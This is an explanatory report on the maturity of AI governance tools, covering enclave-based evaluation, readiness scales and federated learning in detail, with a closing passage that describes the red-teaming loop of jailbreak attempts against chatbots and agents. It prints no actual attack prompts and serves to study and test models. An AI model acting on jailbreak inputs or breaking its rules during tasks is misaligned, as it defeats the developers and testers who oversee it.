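# AI governance tools: the gap between research prototypes and routine use

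## What AI governance tools are and how readiness is judged

AI governance tools are technical methods for finding out what an AI system does, checking what its makers say about it, and limiting what people can do with it. They include ways to train on data that several owners cannot pool (federated learning), attack a system to find its weaknesses (adversarial testing), read a model's internal activity (interpretability), and let independent auditors examine a system. Some of these tools are used daily, others have worked in one or two pilots, and many have been proposed but not built.

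Most AI governance tools deal with language models. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its developer trains it by running huge amounts of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model, so developers guard them closely.

Token counting is among the most routine AI governance tools. Each time a customer sends a request to a commercial model, the provider counts the tokens (the fragments of words in which the model reads and writes) and returns the count with the answer. Customers pay by this count, and a regulator trying to estimate how much computation a customer uses could start from the same records. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the product documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four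 count tokens this way at production scale.

Double-blind evaluation, in which the model's owner cannot see the questions and the tester cannot see the model, is much newer. When Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot in August 2026, it noted that testers had long relied on contracts and no-logging promises to keep their questions secret. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the first live use on a proprietary model with a closed set of questions. Google DeepMind worked with the benchmark consortium MLCommons and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that encrypts data in memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. A second test, with Singapore's AI safety institute, used private prompts meant to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context.

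Enclave protection works, but when Ansari checked in May 2026, none of the four providers offered enclave-protected models through its ordinary customer interface. The chips and cloud infrastructure already supported enclaves, and Ansari attributes the gap to product decisions.

### Technical AI governance

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Governance here means the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. The definition excludes work that directly makes a model safer or more capable, unless that work also serves governance. For example, it covers a test that lets a regulator find out whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but not the safety work of training the chatbot to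 refuse them.

One taxonomy arranges the field as a grid. Its rows are six capacities, which are things a regulator, auditor or developer may want to be able to do.

| Capacity | What it means | A problem from the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating systems and their effects on society | Making evaluations reliable |
| Access | Letting outsiders use systems and data at an acceptable cost to privacy | Third-party access to models |
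| Verification | Checking claims about a system | Confirming where a chip is |
| Security | Protecting components from theft, tampering and misuse | Preventing model theft |
| Operationalisation | Turning principles and laws into technical requirements | Translating policy goals into standards |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI develops and what it does to the world | Mapping supply chains |

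The grid's columns are four targets: data, compute (the chips and data centres), models and algorithms, and deployment. Assessment, access, verification and security are each paired with every target, which gives sixteen cells. Operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring each cover all four targets together.

Adversarial testing of a model is the obvious example of assessment, and *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) places it in the cell for assessment of models. A good example of access is an earlier enclave trial, described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). Anthropic supplied a model, the British government's AI institute supplied evaluation code and biology questions, and the non-profit OpenMined ran both in an enclave. The trial was a rehearsal with no real secrets at stake, since the model was GPT-2 and the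 questions came from a public dataset.

One kind of verification is locating a chip, which matters if a government has banned its export to certain countries. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after ten milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, and using several servers in different places narrows down the area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the software version as a few years from use and a tamper-resistant hardware version as a research problem.

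A tool listed in the grid may not exist in working form. Reuel and colleagues call many of the tools they list "hypothetical and speculative" and do not claim that anyone can build them. Bucknall gives watermarking, which embeds a machine-readable signal in AI output, as an example of policy moving ahead of the technology. Policymakers embraced it while it was still unclear whether a watermark could survive deliberate attempts to remove it. Rewording a text may be enough to remove its watermark.

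Reuel and colleagues also warn against techno-solutionism, or relying only on technical fixes for social problems that often involve values. Such fixes can escape democratic oversight and create new problems. For example, hardware that reveals secret training runs could also let a government spy on people using the same chips for legitimate work. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a summary of the paper from the think tank interface, co-author Lisa Soder says a purely techno-solutionist approach "is unlikely to succeed".

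### Readiness levels

NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* sets out the standard nine-step scale engineers use to rate how mature a technology is. At TRL 1, researchers have observed and reported the basic principles. At TRL 3 there is a proof of concept, and at TRL 4 the components work together in a laboratory. At TRL 7 a prototype runs in its real operating environment, at TRL 8 the finished system passes its qualification tests, and at TRL 9 it has succeeded on an actual mission. Each step ends with a document, from a peer-reviewed publication at TRL 1 to recorded mission results at TRL 9.

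On this scale, token counting is clearly a 9. Double-blind evaluation is harder to rate. A prototype has run with a commercial model and private questions, which suggests a 7, but two tests of one lightweight model are weak evidence for that rating.

Ansari's hardware study groups the nine levels into four tiers, from "currently deployable" (TRL 7 to 9) down to "speculative" (TRL 1), and sorts twenty hardware tools into them. The tools an international treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are among the least mature. *Beyond Training* rates another twenty tools, which act when people use a model, and puts fifteen in the top tier. The two results are not directly comparable, although Ansari calls the scales identical, because a tool needs only a functional prototype to reach the top tier in the hardware study, while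 *Beyond Training* requires a major provider to have the underlying technology in production. The rating in *Beyond Training* also covers only that technology, not whether the tool is good enough for governance.

A deeper problem with TRLs is that NASA had in mind hardware and software that do the same thing every time (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026, *RAIL*). An AI system's behaviour depends on the data it learned from, involves chance, and can get worse when its inputs change. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, give military examples: a target recogniser that excels in clear weather may fail in fog, and one that learned mostly from desert images may struggle in jungle. Either could legitimately reach TRL 7 if its field demonstration took place in the desert in clear weather. Many governance tools, such as filters that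 spot harmful requests, are often machine-learning systems themselves, so they have the same problem.

The models these tools are applied to also change. Developers replace them within months, and Bucknall points out that the same evaluation can give different results on different versions of one model. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a scale that allows for such changes. It runs from 0, pure theory, to 9, deployment, and a system ranks only as high as its least mature part. A project can also move down the scale, which the paper calls a switchback. A team that finds a flaw in its prototype may go back to research, and any change to a component of a deployed system means a return to level 7, where engineers test how the parts work together, or to a lower level. Level 9 requires continuous monitoring for drift,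 the gradual divergence of live data from the training data.

The rule on changes is severe for a governance tool that depends on one model, because every new release changes a component. The tool would drop to level 7 several times a year and have to requalify each time, which seems right. The scale's drawback, as Vasquez and colleagues observe, is that using it requires internal records that outsiders rarely see. It therefore suits a team grading its own work much better than it suits a regulator.

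Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024) proposed a different measure, the AI Readiness Level, in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*. It keeps the idea of levels and adds five criteria: alignment (whether the system pursues what its users intend), justified confidence (whether test evidence supports trusting it), governance, data readiness and human readiness. A system that falls short on any one of these cannot make up for it with excellent engineering, so a product at TRL 9 can score 1 on this scale. Vasquez and colleagues report that result as a finding from case studies, but the systems in the original paper were hypothetical. They illustrate how the scoring works and are not evidence of how many real products would fail.

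There is some evidence from practice for the human criterion. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two AI systems in a large public education system, one that estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs and one that screens recorded speech for signs of learning difficulty. Both were technically viable but stalled. The photograph project collected data and built an early model within two months, then spent more than six months negotiating approvals and access to additional schools. Before the speech system could go beyond a small pilot, reviewers wanted a way to refer children to qualified staff and rules on who could see a child's risk score. These cases show that a system can be ready before the institution around it is, but two accounts from people close to the projects cannot show how common this is.

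Vasquez and colleagues combine several of these ideas into one scale. They start with the level that the testing environment supports, then lower it to the level of the worst known gap in six areas, including data quality and the legality of using the data. They treat any area that a description does not mention as neutral. This makes sense for sorting graduate theses, which they tested it on, but it is too generous for governance tools because a vendor could raise a tool's score by leaving out known gaps.

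### Five questions for judging a tool

A single readiness level also does not show which part of a tool is weak. Five plain questions are more useful, and an unanswered question should count against the tool.

One test of readiness is whether a governance tool works under real conditions, which include people trying to defeat it. Cloud companies can train classifiers that use signs such as power use and network traffic to recognise which customers are training AI models. Ansari's hardware study cites 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but that figure comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their work. All four providers that Ansari examined filter model outputs in production. Yet of twelve combinations of adversary and skill level, Ansari rates this filtering adequate against two, partly adequate against five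 and inadequate against five.

One test of a tool's readiness is whether its error rates are known. A detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real case, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often it does each. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time in both directions, and 100 of 10,000 computing jobs are relevant to a regulator. It catches 95 of them but also flags 495 others, so only about one alarm in six is correct. For some tools, even basic accuracy figures are missing. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training.

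Readiness depends partly on the money and time a tool requires, which vary widely. Ansari cites an estimate that locating chips by timed signals would take a few dozen servers and cost less than a million dollars over several years. Leading manufacturers would need 18 months to four years to develop meters built into chips, and the meters would take four more years to spread widely enough to matter. Running costs can also reduce the quality of an evaluation, because a statistically sound result requires repeated runs and, as Bucknall notes, each run costs money.

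Readiness depends partly on who can operate the tool. In the GPT-2 trial, OpenMined handled the enclave for both sides. If a method needs a specialist intermediary each time, the number of specialists limits how many organisations can use it, even if the method is sound. An alarm is also of little use unless the staff who receive it include someone with the training and authority to act on it.

Readiness depends partly on whether an outsider can check the result. Compute rules in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and Ansari found no independent technical means of checking them in any of the three. Ansari rates the reporting of a model's test results as deployable, but readers likewise have only the developer's word that the tests took place as described. The GPT-2 trial provided firmer evidence, because the enclave issued certificates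 proving that it had run only the code both parties had approved.

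## Federated learning: training together without pooling data

Federated learning lets several data holders train one model together while each keeps its own raw data. Each participant trains a copy of the model and sends back only the changed copy. This is useful to hospitals that cannot legally pool patient records, and to a phone maker that would rather not collect everything its customers type. Phones were the first application. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), and most systems in service still use their averaging rule or something close to it.

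Among governance tools, federated learning belongs under access because it lets people use data they are not allowed to see. Its readiness depends heavily on who is using it. Technology companies have run it on phones for years, but few projects among hospitals, banks or laboratories have got past a pilot.

### One training round

Engineers call the participants clients and the computer that coordinates them the server. A round has four steps:

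1. The server picks some or all of the clients and sends each of them the current model.
2. Each client trains that model on its own records for a while, which changes the model's weights.
3. Each client sends its new weights to the server. The records stay where they are.
4. The server averages the weights, and the average becomes the current model for the next round.

The averaging rule in step 4 is called federated averaging:

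*w* = Σ (*nₖ*/*n*) · *wₖ*

Here *wₖ* is the value that client *k* sends back for a particular weight, *nₖ* is the number of records client *k* holds, and *n* is the number of records everyone holds together. Suppose three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records train a model that has just one weight, and they send back 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The new value is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.36 = 0.53.

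A plain average would give 0.43, so the largest hospital's value shifts the result towards itself. Training a real model repeats this calculation for each of its millions or billions of weights.

If every client takes only one small training step before reporting, the weighted average is exactly the step that a single computer would have taken if it trained on all 10,000 records. But this requires a full exchange of models for every step, and training takes many thousands of steps. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less, so they let each client take many steps between exchanges, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

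The resulting model no longer exactly matches one trained on pooled data. Clients' models drift apart between rounds, especially if their data differ, and averaging two good models can produce a bad one. McMahan and colleagues demonstrated this with two small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The average of the two performed very badly when they started training from different random weights, but it beat both when they started from the same random weights and then trained on different data. The server therefore sends the clients the same model at the start of every round.

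McMahan and colleagues did more than 2,000 training runs, all in a controlled setting. They explicitly left out clients that never reply, clients that send corrupted updates, and data that change during training. People who operate federations today spend much of their time on these problems.

### What an update can reveal

In federated learning, records stay where they are held, but the model updates sent out can still reveal some of what they contain. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and usually contains much less, though what remains may still include the sensitive part. They give the example of a simple model with one weight for each word in the dictionary. Training it on a message changes only the weights of the words in that message, so anyone who compares the model before and after can tell which words the user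 typed.

Larger networks are harder to attack because each example changes many weights at once, but attacks on them still work. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) lists two kinds. Gradient inversion reconstructs training examples from an update, and membership inference works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data come from an addiction clinic, membership inference can reveal that someone was a patient there.

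One defence is secure aggregation, which lets the server learn the total of all the updates without seeing any single one. It can work with random numbers that cancel out. In the hospital example the server needs only the sum of each hospital's value times its number of records, which is 200 + 1,500 + 3,600 = 5,300. Dividing by 10,000 gives 0.53. Before sending anything, each pair of hospitals privately agrees on a random number that one will add and the other subtract. Say the first and second hospitals pick 4,000, the first and third pick 2,500, and the second and third pick 1,000. They then send:

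- first hospital: 200 + 4,000 + 2,500 = 6,700
- second hospital: 1,500 − 4,000 + 1,000 = −1,500
- third hospital: 3,600 − 2,500 − 1,000 = 100

None of these numbers means anything alone, yet they add up to 5,300.

Because the sum is exact, the model loses no accuracy, but the method requires extra computing and messaging. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of heart-disease research, describes a survival model that used a related technique. That model ranked patients by risk as well as one trained on pooled data (both scored 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but its running time grew with the number of clients.

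Secure aggregation is weaker in a small federation than in a large one. If the first two hospitals share their numbers with each other, they can subtract their own 1,700 from the total and recover the third hospital's 3,600. With thousands of phones, thousands of participants would have to collude to do the same. Secure aggregation also makes faulty or malicious updates harder to detect, because the server cannot see individual updates.

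Secure aggregation does nothing about what people can learn from the finished model. Differential privacy does. The client or the server caps how far any one person's data can move the update, then adds random noise to cover the movement that remains. The formal definition compares two training runs that differ only in whether they include one person's data. For every set *S* of possible results, it requires

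P(result in *S* with the person) ≤ e^ε · P(result in *S* without the person),

and the same with the two runs swapped. (Practical systems usually allow a tiny chance of breaking the bound.) A smaller ε means more noise and a stronger guarantee. With ε = 1, one person's participation can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 5, the factor is 148.

In *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, Mir, Abbas and Lee (2026) reviewed 38 papers, 24 of which used differential privacy, and concluded that ε between 1 and 5 typically keeps accuracy adequate. Patients get much stronger privacy protection at 1 than at 5. Mir and colleagues also found that researchers usually took ε from earlier papers or trial runs and gave little argument for what suits a clinic.

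The amount of noise needed also depends on whose data it is meant to hide. One phone among a million barely moves the average, so a little noise is enough. Leaving the largest hospital out of the example moves the average from 0.53 to 0.425, and enough noise to hide that change would also obscure the result. Hospitals can protect individual patients instead, which takes less noise but leaves the hospital's overall patterns visible. This may be the wrong choice for scientific institutions because, as Kotevska and colleagues note, the institution itself is often what needs protecting.

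Homomorphic encryption avoids the noise by letting the server do arithmetic on encrypted updates, but it is much slower than ordinary computing. Mir and colleagues estimate that it is 10 to 100 times slower. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes and technology for Congress, gives a worst case of a million times slower in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026). The estimates differ because the slowdown depends on the encryption scheme and the calculation. Even the lower estimate makes the method too slow for training large models. Secure enclaves are faster, but they require trust in the chip maker.

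### Phones and institutions

Cross-device federated learning, which trains a model across many users' phones or other devices, is a mature technology. According to the GAO, many companies use federated methods to train predictive text models while keeping customers' raw data on their phones.

The cross-device setting avoids most of the difficulties. One company writes the keyboard app, runs the server, owns the model and chooses the privacy settings. It can update the software on every phone. Phones take part only while they are charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, so their owners barely notice, and if one phone drops out, there are plenty of others. Nobody has to label the data, because the next word a user types is the correct answer.

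Cross-silo federated learning joins a few organisations, each of which has its own lawyers, firewall and file formats and can refuse to take part. Losing one participant can mean losing most of the data. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) quotes a software provider who thinks the two settings deserve separate names because "the challenges are so different".

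Hospital firewalls can make federated learning harder to set up. In *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026), a German and a Dutch centre trained a model to outline healthy organs on scans of children who need abdominal radiotherapy. Neither has many such patients. Their firewalls blocked direct communication, so the German computer uploaded its weights to a cloud storage service, and a stand-in client inside the Dutch network fetched them and passed them to the server. The averaged model went back by the same route. This worked, but such a workaround has to be designed and approved separately for each new pair of institutions.

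### How many health studies reach real use

Health care has produced the most careful counts of how often cross-silo projects move beyond research. The best-known figure is now dated. Teo, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Federated machine learning in healthcare*, searched the literature up to August 2023 and kept 612 of 22,693 papers. Only 5.2% of the 612, about 32 papers, applied federated learning in real life. Most of the others were proofs of concept.

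Newer reviews have not found a higher proportion of deployments. Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues (2026), in *Federated learning in healthcare*, examined 772 papers indexed in the medical database PubMed from 2016 onwards and judged 25 (3.2%) to be genuine deployments. The models in those 25 generally performed almost as well as models trained on pooled data. Pitsik and colleagues therefore attribute the shortage of deployments mainly to infrastructure and organisation rather than the algorithms, though they also list uneven data and untested privacy mechanisms as obstacles.

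The 13% reported by Mir and colleagues is not evidence of progress and should carry very little weight. It represents five of 38 papers, all from 2020 to 2024 and all chosen because they discuss ethics. The reviewers also excluded 74 papers for lack of clinical validation, which would raise the share of real projects among those left. They describe the five as having real-world validation in one place and as clinical deployments in another, although the two are different.

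Li and colleagues reviewed only 22 heart-disease studies, but they looked more closely at whether each federation was real. Nine studies used data from genuinely separate institutions, five partly met that standard, and eight mainly simulated a federation by splitting one dataset. Simulation leaves out the firewalls and most of the differences between hospitals. Only six studies tested the model at a site or on a population that had not contributed to training. None described a complete plan for monitoring and updating the model once doctors were using it, and Li and colleagues rated 18 as having a high risk of bias.

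The individual results in that review temper both optimism and pessimism. They use a score called AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.

| Task | Trained at single sites | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting thickened heart muscle, three training sites | 0.79–0.82 | 0.90–0.96 | not given |
| Predicting death within 30 days of a heart-valve procedure, 16 hospitals | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
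| Predicting poor outcomes in emergency triage, two hospitals | 0.910 | 0.896 | not given |

Federation helped a great deal in the first case, slightly in the second and not at all in the third. In the second case, the model's risk estimates were also less reliable at some hospitals than at others, a difference that AUC does not measure. A hospital with plenty of its own data may gain nothing by joining.

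All these percentages are based on papers rather than running systems. A network that trains models every week may publish once or never, while a single successful run between two hospitals can count as a deployment. The share of deployments would also fall if the number of working federations doubled while simulation papers tripled. So the drop from 5.2% to 3.2% does not show that use is declining, particularly as the two reviews searched different databases and applied different criteria. Each review did find only a few dozen papers on real operation.

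### The American national laboratories

The largest documented cross-silo projects are in American government laboratories, and Kotevska and colleagues describe two of them. One joins Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the three nuclear weapons laboratories. Commercial language models have little information about weapons research because the relevant documents are not on the internet, and the laboratories cannot easily share them even with each other.

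The team first continued the training of Llama 3 language models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights on public scientific papers that had appeared since the models were built, divided equally among the three sites. At each laboratory, a client program ran on a login node, a shared computer through which staff reach a supercomputer. The client submitted training jobs to the supercomputer and sent the resulting weights to the server through an encrypted tunnel. Livermore used AMD chips and the other two sites used NVIDIA chips. Training speed rose almost in proportion to the number of machines with both kinds of chip.

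Federated training across three sites saved less time than it ideally would. Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, reports that one site needed 20 hours to train the smallest model on all the papers and 45 hours to train the 8-billion-weight model. Three sites working in parallel would ideally take a third as long, about 7 and 15 hours, but the federated runs took 11 and 28, partly because they sometimes waited in a queue for the supercomputers. Carlson's results did not yet include a federated time for the largest model.

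By December 2025 the laboratories had a prototype called Chandler. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* credits a memorandum of understanding in which the three laboratories' computing executives settled how to manage data and transfer weights. Kotevska and colleagues report that the team has since made the system production-ready, installed it on classified machines, including the El Capitan supercomputer, and trained models on the laboratories' proprietary data, but Carlson says that barriers to widespread adoption at the laboratories remain. Both accounts give training speeds but no scores for how well the federated model answers questions, so outsiders cannot tell how much the laboratories gained.

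The second project connected four supercomputers that serve open science: Aurora and Polaris at Argonne, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Perlmutter at Berkeley. Together they use chips from three manufacturers. The team reserved 64 machines in each supercomputer for the same period, which provided more than 1,700 GPUs (the processors used for AI training). It then trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on chemistry questions. Each supercomputer received a different kind of question, to imitate institutions with different specialities. For example, Aurora received questions about chemical reactions, and Polaris received questions about the properties of molecules.

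Over eight rounds, the model's loss on test questions, a measure of how badly it predicts the correct text, fell from 1.39 to 0.37. If this is the usual loss for language models, the typical probability it gave the correct next token rose from about 25% to about 69%. The federated model also consistently beat the models that each facility trained alone. That is encouraging but not very surprising, since each of those had seen only one kind of question. A comparison with a model trained on the whole dataset would be more informative. Kotevska and colleagues do not report one, but the dataset is public, so someone could run it.

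#### Memory, reliability and queues

Memory ran out first. One copy of the 70-billion-weight model takes about 130 gigabytes, and the computer that does the averaging has to hold several copies. In the weapons laboratories, the averaging ran on login nodes that other staff were using at the same time. Laboratory teams and software developers worked together to fix this by compressing the weights before sending them and streaming them from files instead of loading everything at once. Carlson no longer considers memory a bottleneck. The problem was also partly local, because a federation that rents its server from a cloud company can rent a bigger one. For models with a trillion weights, though, Kotevska and colleagues expect that sending all the weights will become impractical and that clients will have to send small add-ons or partial changes.

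Reliability is harder to achieve because longer runs on more machines give more chances for failure, and a failure at one site can stop the others. The software needs to save the state of the whole federation so that a run can resume where it broke off. Carlson also complains that the server and clients must stay in constant contact even though they are active only a very small part of the time. A connection that drops while they are idle can still end a run.

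Job queues are another obstacle to federated learning across supercomputers. Users normally submit a job and wait their turn, and the wait varies unpredictably from one facility to another. Under ordinary federated averaging, the whole round waits for the slowest site. The four-supercomputer run avoided this by reserving all the machines in advance, which few projects could arrange. In a smaller study without reservations, waiting sometimes took up most of the total time. A method called FedQueue takes the expected wait into account. In a simulation that replayed recorded queue times, it reached its target accuracy 60% faster than the alternatives, but it is still unproven on live queues.

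#### Privacy at this scale

The privacy controls are the least mature part of both projects. Only weights leave a weapons laboratory, and security reviews and institutional rules manage the risk that the weights reveal information about the data. Kotevska and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how much a model of this size leaks under realistic conditions across several sites. Improved forms of differential privacy have worked in controlled experiments but not on deployed systems this large. According to Sandia Lab News, research continues on keeping the model from memorising the laboratories' data.

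This may be acceptable to three laboratories that have the same government owner and whose staff hold security clearances, but competing companies would have much less reason to accept it. The training infrastructure has reached the upper readiness levels and the privacy protection has not, so a federation that needs strong protection should judge its readiness by the lower rating.

### Why federations stall

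The national laboratories had money, engineers and a common owner. Kuo and colleagues studied what stops organizations without those advantages. Between May and September 2025 they interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo projects, mostly in health and finance, and compared the interviews with the 200 most-cited papers on the subject. The papers concentrate on reducing communication and on coping with data that differ between clients, but few interviewees called communication a major problem. They talked about contracts, trust between partners, privacy law and people who had never heard of federated learning.

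Problems often start before training. One interviewee said that many companies still keep their data in Excel sheets. Another described two organisations that used different names, "address" and "location", for the same field. This is easy to fix, but each organisation first needs permission to show the other its list of fields. A team building a fraud detector had to use industry averages because the company it was working with would not reveal its own fraud rate. Hospital IT departments refused to give developers administrator access, so someone would probably have to visit the hospital.

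Practitioners did worry about uneven data, but more about fairness than about the mathematics. In the three-hospital example, the smallest hospital supplies 10% of the records and gets the same model as the hospital that supplies 60%, and large organisations notice this imbalance. Researchers have devised formulas for measuring and rewarding contributions, but the organisations in these projects did not use them. They chose partners of roughly their own size and shared the model equally, which avoids disputes but excludes the small institutions that would benefit most.

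Every interviewee's project also relied on legal contracts, and every deployment had one trusted coordinator. Some providers used neither differential privacy nor encryption, and reassured their clients with accreditation, governance staff and the fact that no raw data leave the site. A contract may let a hospital sue after a breach, but it doesn't stop a curious partner from analysing a model update. If this is common, much of the privacy in working federations depends on participants behaving well rather than on the protections described in technical papers.

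The comparison should not be taken too literally. A contract dispute is a poor topic for a machine-learning paper, so some mismatch is inevitable. Ten of the 21 interviewees worked for providers of federated-learning platforms, whose business includes providing the coordination that the study found lacking. Many of the projects were also small. One interviewee's institutions had from a few dozen to a few hundred records each, and sending a small model between them takes almost no time. Communication becomes a problem with models as large as those at the weapons laboratories, where Carlson found two of the three software packages still somewhat slow.

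Federated learning also poses engineering problems. *Understanding Developer Pain Points in Federated Learning* (Saed, Alam and Roy, 2026) analysed 495 questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow and 9,116 problem reports and proposed code changes from 92 open-source projects. Developers struggled with installation, incompatible software versions, unstable training and wrongly calculated test scores. Privacy features were another persistent difficulty. People post such questions only after their organisation has let them start, so these findings fit with those of Kuo and colleagues, with organisational barriers stopping many projects early and software problems slowing down the rest.

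Government bodies have found similar obstacles to the use of privacy-enhancing technologies in general, which include federated learning, differential privacy and computing on encrypted data. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had been urging organisations to use them but saw that few did. In February 2024 it invited more than 30 representatives of suppliers, companies and public bodies to a workshop. The ICO's *Tackling barriers to privacy-enhancing technologies adoption* records that potential users, especially in the public sector, knew far less about the technologies than the suppliers did. These potential users could not estimate costs or show their managers a return, and they lacked the mix of legal, financial and technical staff needed to make a case for adoption.

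Legal doubts made this worse, because participants were unsure which legal basis allowed them to share personal information through these tools and who would count as the controller, the party responsible for it under data protection law. They also disagreed about the purpose. Suppliers advertised data that no longer identify anyone and so escape some of the rules, but hospitals often have to re-identify patients to treat them.

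Two years later, in May 2026, the GAO reported similar problems in the US: little federal guidance on how or when to use the technologies, high costs and a shortage of skills. But it called the technologies "largely mature", whereas some people at the ICO workshop had worried that the market was immature. Both can be right, because the techniques work and phone companies use them daily, but a hospital that wants to buy one still can't easily compare products, prices or legal consequences.

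Costs are especially hard to estimate. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, compares a federation that has added privacy protection to an ordinary central database. The federation saves the cost of copying, storing and guarding all the data in one place, and it can train on new records without importing them first. But it needs extra computing or special hardware and staff who are hard to find, and its software is less mature. The unit gives no figures because the costs depend on the case, but a finance director will want an estimate.

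### How federations start and last

Projects do best when the participants need something they cannot get alone. Kuo and colleagues found that it was better to start a project from an immediate demand for data than from a research idea. One researcher said a finance project failed because the researchers wanted it more than the company did. Rare childhood cancers are a clear example of need, because no single country has enough patients with the rarest tumours. NIST's *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a blog post by the American standards institute and the British government, describes a plan to let researchers analyse British and American cancer registries together without moving the records.

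It also helps to agree on the rules before writing code. Peltonen and Chomutare (2026) draw this lesson in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* from a network of nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries that spent three years on language models for medical records. Firewall settings alone took weeks. The partners spent months on a common model and a code of conduct because each institution needed a formal way to handle risk and liability. Even "data quality" meant different things to doctors, lawyers and computer scientists. Participants in the initial workshops had correctly predicted the main problems, including security worries and mismatched equipment.

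Peltonen and Chomutare recommend spending most of the budget on coordination, governance and communication across professions. They also suggest tiers of membership, so that a small hospital can contribute data or one kind of expertise without staffing every part of the project. This would admit institutions that are excluded when every member must contribute equally. Their evidence comes from one network, which they helped run. The success they claim is that nine institutions worked together, and they do not report a model in clinical use. Still, their advice is consistent with the weapons laboratories' experience, where one memorandum covered both data management and the transfer of weights.

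A dedicated coordinator can do much of this work for the participants. Some of the platform companies that Kuo and colleagues interviewed handle contracts and installation as well as software, and some offer a sandbox, a copy of the system with made-up data that clients can try before committing. Once a network has agreed on its tests and contracts, later members can adopt them instead of negotiating their own. But members then depend on the coordinator, and if it fails or loses their trust, the federation has no obvious replacement.

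Each site also has to approve code from outside. Kotevska and colleagues favour a system in which independent reviewers sign a program after checking it, and each site decides whose signatures to accept. Hospitals would then not each have to inspect the same software, but the field has not yet agreed on common formats for programs or signatures.

Federations that last tend to keep working on their shared data formats. The European Health Data & Evidence Network has converted more than 210 data sources in 30 countries to a common format, and Peltonen and Chomutare attribute its success to years of investment in training, meetings and upkeep. Its members mainly run statistical analyses on their own records and share the results, which is simpler than training a neural network together. Several of the people Kuo and colleagues spoke to thought simpler tasks like these were a more realistic start.

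*Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) presents a newer project that aims for the same permanence in model training. Its open-source network is designed to let hospitals join once and then run many studies, without having to find patients, clean data and settle usage rights again each time. The developers are installing it for ten hospitals in nine countries, with records of 800,000 patients. So far they have tested it only with all the sites running on one shared server, so the tests did not involve hospital firewalls.

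## Adversarial testing: attacking a system to find its weaknesses

In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, some testers try to persuade a chatbot to help with a weapon. Others give ordinary work to an agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser) and see whether it breaks the rules.

Adversarial testing is much closer to routine use than federated learning, which stalls mostly on agreements between institutions. It needs fewer of these agreements because a developer can attack its own model and outsiders can attack any model they can log in to. The difficulty is interpreting the results, since a successful attack proves that a weakness exists but a failed one may only mean that the attacker lacked skill.

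### The testing loop

Testers first define the threat by stating who might attack and what they would gain by succeeding. "Biological misuse" is too vague to test, but "a person with no laboratory training gets usable instructions for growing a listed pathogen" is specific enough that two judges who read the same answer should usually agree on whether the attack worked.

People or another model then produce attempts, which are inputs such as a single question, a long conversation or a document that the system has to read. A judge, either a human expert or a model with written criteria, decides from the system's output whether each attempt succeeded. Testers call an input a jailbreak if it gets a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. The developer fixes the failures by retraining the model or by adjusting its classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs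 and outputs. Then the testers try again.

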